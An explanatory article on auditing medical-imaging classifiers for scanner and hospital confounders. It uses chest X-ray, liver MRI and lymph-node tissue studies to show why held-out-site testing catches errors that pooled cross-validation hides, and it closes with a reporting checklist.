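A correction can succeed on data from the hospital where a model was trained and fail at other hospitals. In a 2024 study described by MIT, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Most of the networks were less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. The researchers tried two kinds of correction. One rewarded better performance in the worst-performing group, and the other used adversarial training to remove demographic information.

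Both worked fairly well on new patients from the Boston hospital, with little loss of overall accuracy. On data from five other hospitals, overall accuracy stayed high, but some of the corrected models had large gaps between groups. The adversarial models were slightly fairer there than the others. Yang and Zhang's team therefore advised hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients, and to train their own models if they have enough data.

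Held-out-site evaluation tests for this problem before a classifier reaches a new hospital. In the simplest form, developers train on all sites but one, test on the remaining site, and repeat until they have tested on every site. Howard and colleagues' site-separated cross-validation does the same with groups of hospitals. The held-out site must not influence any choice, including the network's design, the cut-off or the remedy, because the developers would then be partly fitting the classifier to the site meant to test it.

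Developers should report the AUC separately for each site. Where they can, they should also hold out several sites in turn, since a shortcut may happen to work at one of them.

### An error that pooled testing hid

Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, show how much the choice of test can matter. Fibrosis is scarring of the liver, and cirrhosis is its most severe stage. The study used 460 MRI examinations from three scanners: 157 from scanner A (38% with cirrhosis), 230 from B1 (61%) and 73 from B2 (52%). The scanner therefore carried some information about the disease.

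They compared a deep network, which read a single series of images from each examination, with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest used 198 measurements of the liver's shape, brightness and texture from up to seven series. They first tested it with pooled cross-validation, in which every scanner contributes to every training set. Its AUC for cirrhosis on scanner B2 was 0.726, but fell to 0.171 when they trained it without any examinations from B2.

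An AUC that far below 0.5 means the forest ranked most pairs of patients in the wrong order. Pritha and colleagues traced the problem to a cropping error. For some image orientations, the software had placed the crop outside the liver, so the crop was empty in 115 examinations, and 189 of the 198 measurements had defaulted to zero.

On scanners A and B1, 74 of the 93 patients with empty crops had cirrhosis (80%), compared with 52% of all patients on those scanners. On B2, none of the 22 patients with empty crops had it. A forest trained on A and B1 could therefore learn that zeros mean cirrhosis, which was always wrong on B2. In pooled testing, the training data included patients with empty crops from B2, so the forest could learn the exception and the test did not reveal the error.

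| Forest's AUC for cirrhosis on B2 | Pooled | B2 held out |
|---|---|---|
| With the cropping error | 0.726 | 0.171 |
| After correcting it | 0.568 | 0.519 |

Correcting the error lowered the pooled AUC by 0.158, so anyone relying on pooled testing alone would have concluded that the correction made the forest worse. With B2 held out, the same correction raised the AUC by 0.348, although only to about the level of guessing.

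The researchers then simulated other errors by zeroing or shifting the measurements from some of one scanner's examinations. They evaluated the forest with a C index, which extends the AUC to all four stages of fibrosis. Here it is the chance that, of two patients from the same scanner at different stages, the forest gives the higher score to the one with more advanced disease. In 24 simulated settings, the pooled C index never changed by more than 0.013, while the index on the held-out scanner fell by as much as 0.090.

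### Did removing the scanner signal help?

After correcting the crops, Pritha and colleagues compared the two models again. When every scanner contributed to training, the C index was 0.750 for the deep network and 0.723 for the forest. That difference could be due to chance, so pooled testing alone gave no clear reason to prefer the network. On held-out scanners, the C index was 0.646 for the network and 0.561 for the forest, a statistically significant difference.

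They next tried to harmonise the forest's measurements, but matching averages and spreads again failed to hide the scanner. A newly trained probe identified it with an AUC of 0.995 before harmonisation, 1.000 after they standardised each scanner's measurements separately, and 0.999 after ComBat.

The researchers had also planned three changes to the deep network before seeing their results: adding two more MRI series, randomly varying the images' intensity during training, and training adversarially against a scanner classifier. All three made the scanner somewhat harder to identify from the features, lowering the probe's AUC from 0.935 to between 0.857 and 0.928. None improved performance on held-out scanners, where the C index was 0.562, 0.609 and 0.640 respectively, compared with 0.646 for the unchanged network.

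These results show that a lower probe score does not guarantee better transfer, but the scanner signal may still have been harmful. Even at the lowest score, the scanner was easy to recognise, so nobody tested a network without the signal. Across 13 sets of features, those that encoded the scanner less transferred slightly better on average (correlation −0.37), but with so few sets this could easily be chance.

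Averaging the two models' scores gave a higher mean AUC than the deep network across three scanners and two diagnostic tasks (0.651 against 0.627). This advantage depended on one of the six AUCs, which was calculated using the only five B2 patients without substantial fibrosis. Without that AUC, the deep network led by 0.639 to 0.628. The researchers had anticipated this problem and chosen the C index as their main measure before calculating it for any model, because it uses every patient. A different combination reached a C index of 0.687, but they did not count this as a success because they had chosen that combination after seeing the test results.

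A model can also rank patients reasonably well at a new site and still misclassify them. With the default cut-off of 0.5, the deep network's accuracy for cirrhosis was 61.8% on A, 39.1% on B1 and 47.9% on B2, no better than predicting that nobody had it. Setting a separate cut-off for each scanner, using the diagnoses of that scanner's patients, raised accuracy to 64.3%, 73.9% and 71.2%. A new hospital may therefore need labelled local cases to set the cut-off, even if it keeps the model unchanged.

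The held-out tests were not completely independent. The researchers had used B2 to guide earlier development, and the network that outlined the liver had trained on images from all three scanners, though without fibrosis labels. Leaving out the B2 results did not change their conclusions. They have not yet tested those conclusions on patients from outside the dataset.

### The same audit on tissue slides

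Pritha and colleagues repeated the audit on 25,853 patches of lymph-node tissue from four hospitals. They trained a linear classifier to detect tumours using features from three frozen pretrained networks. For DINOv2, a network trained on general photographs, the AUC was 0.998 when patches from the same patient could appear in both training and test sets, but 0.849 when they could not. For Phikon and Phikon-v2, which had trained on tissue images, the difference was at most 0.015.

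They then standardised each hospital's features separately. A linear probe had identified the hospital with an AUC of at least 0.978 before this step, but afterwards it did no better than a probe given no features. The table shows the effect on tumour detection at hospitals held out of training.

| Network | AUC before | AUC after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.877 | 0.872 |
| Phikon | 0.977 | 0.929 |
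| Phikon-v2 | 0.957 | 0.925 |

Removing the linearly readable hospital signal therefore helped none of the networks and lowered the AUC for two of them. If tumours were more common in patches from some hospitals than in patches from others, standardising may also have removed some of the tumour signal, as harmonisation did in the invented two-hospital example.

The hospital signal may not have disappeared either. The researchers tested the tissue features with only a linear probe, and a more flexible one might still have identified the hospital. On the liver measurements, a random-forest probe scored perfectly even after the same kind of standardising.

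### What to report before claiming removal

A report that claims to have removed a confounder should include:

1. **The claim itself.** Name the confounder, and state whether the classifier no longer encodes it or no longer relies on it.
2. **The counts.** Tabulate the confounder against the label in the training, validation and test sets, including the size of the smallest group.
3. **Retrained probes.** Train both a linear and a more flexible probe on the processed images or features, separately for each label where possible.
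4. **A retrained classifier and a control.** Compare it with one that lost the same number of images at random or received a comparable harmless edit.
5. **Results by group and by site.** Give worst-group accuracy and the AUC within each site, with margins of error.
6. **A held-out site.** Report performance there before and after the fix, and disclose any part the site played in development.
7. **The working cut-off.** Give the error rates at the new site with the cut-off that doctors would actually use, and explain how the developers chose it.
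8. **Every remedy tried.** Include the failures, and say which comparisons the researchers planned before seeing any results.
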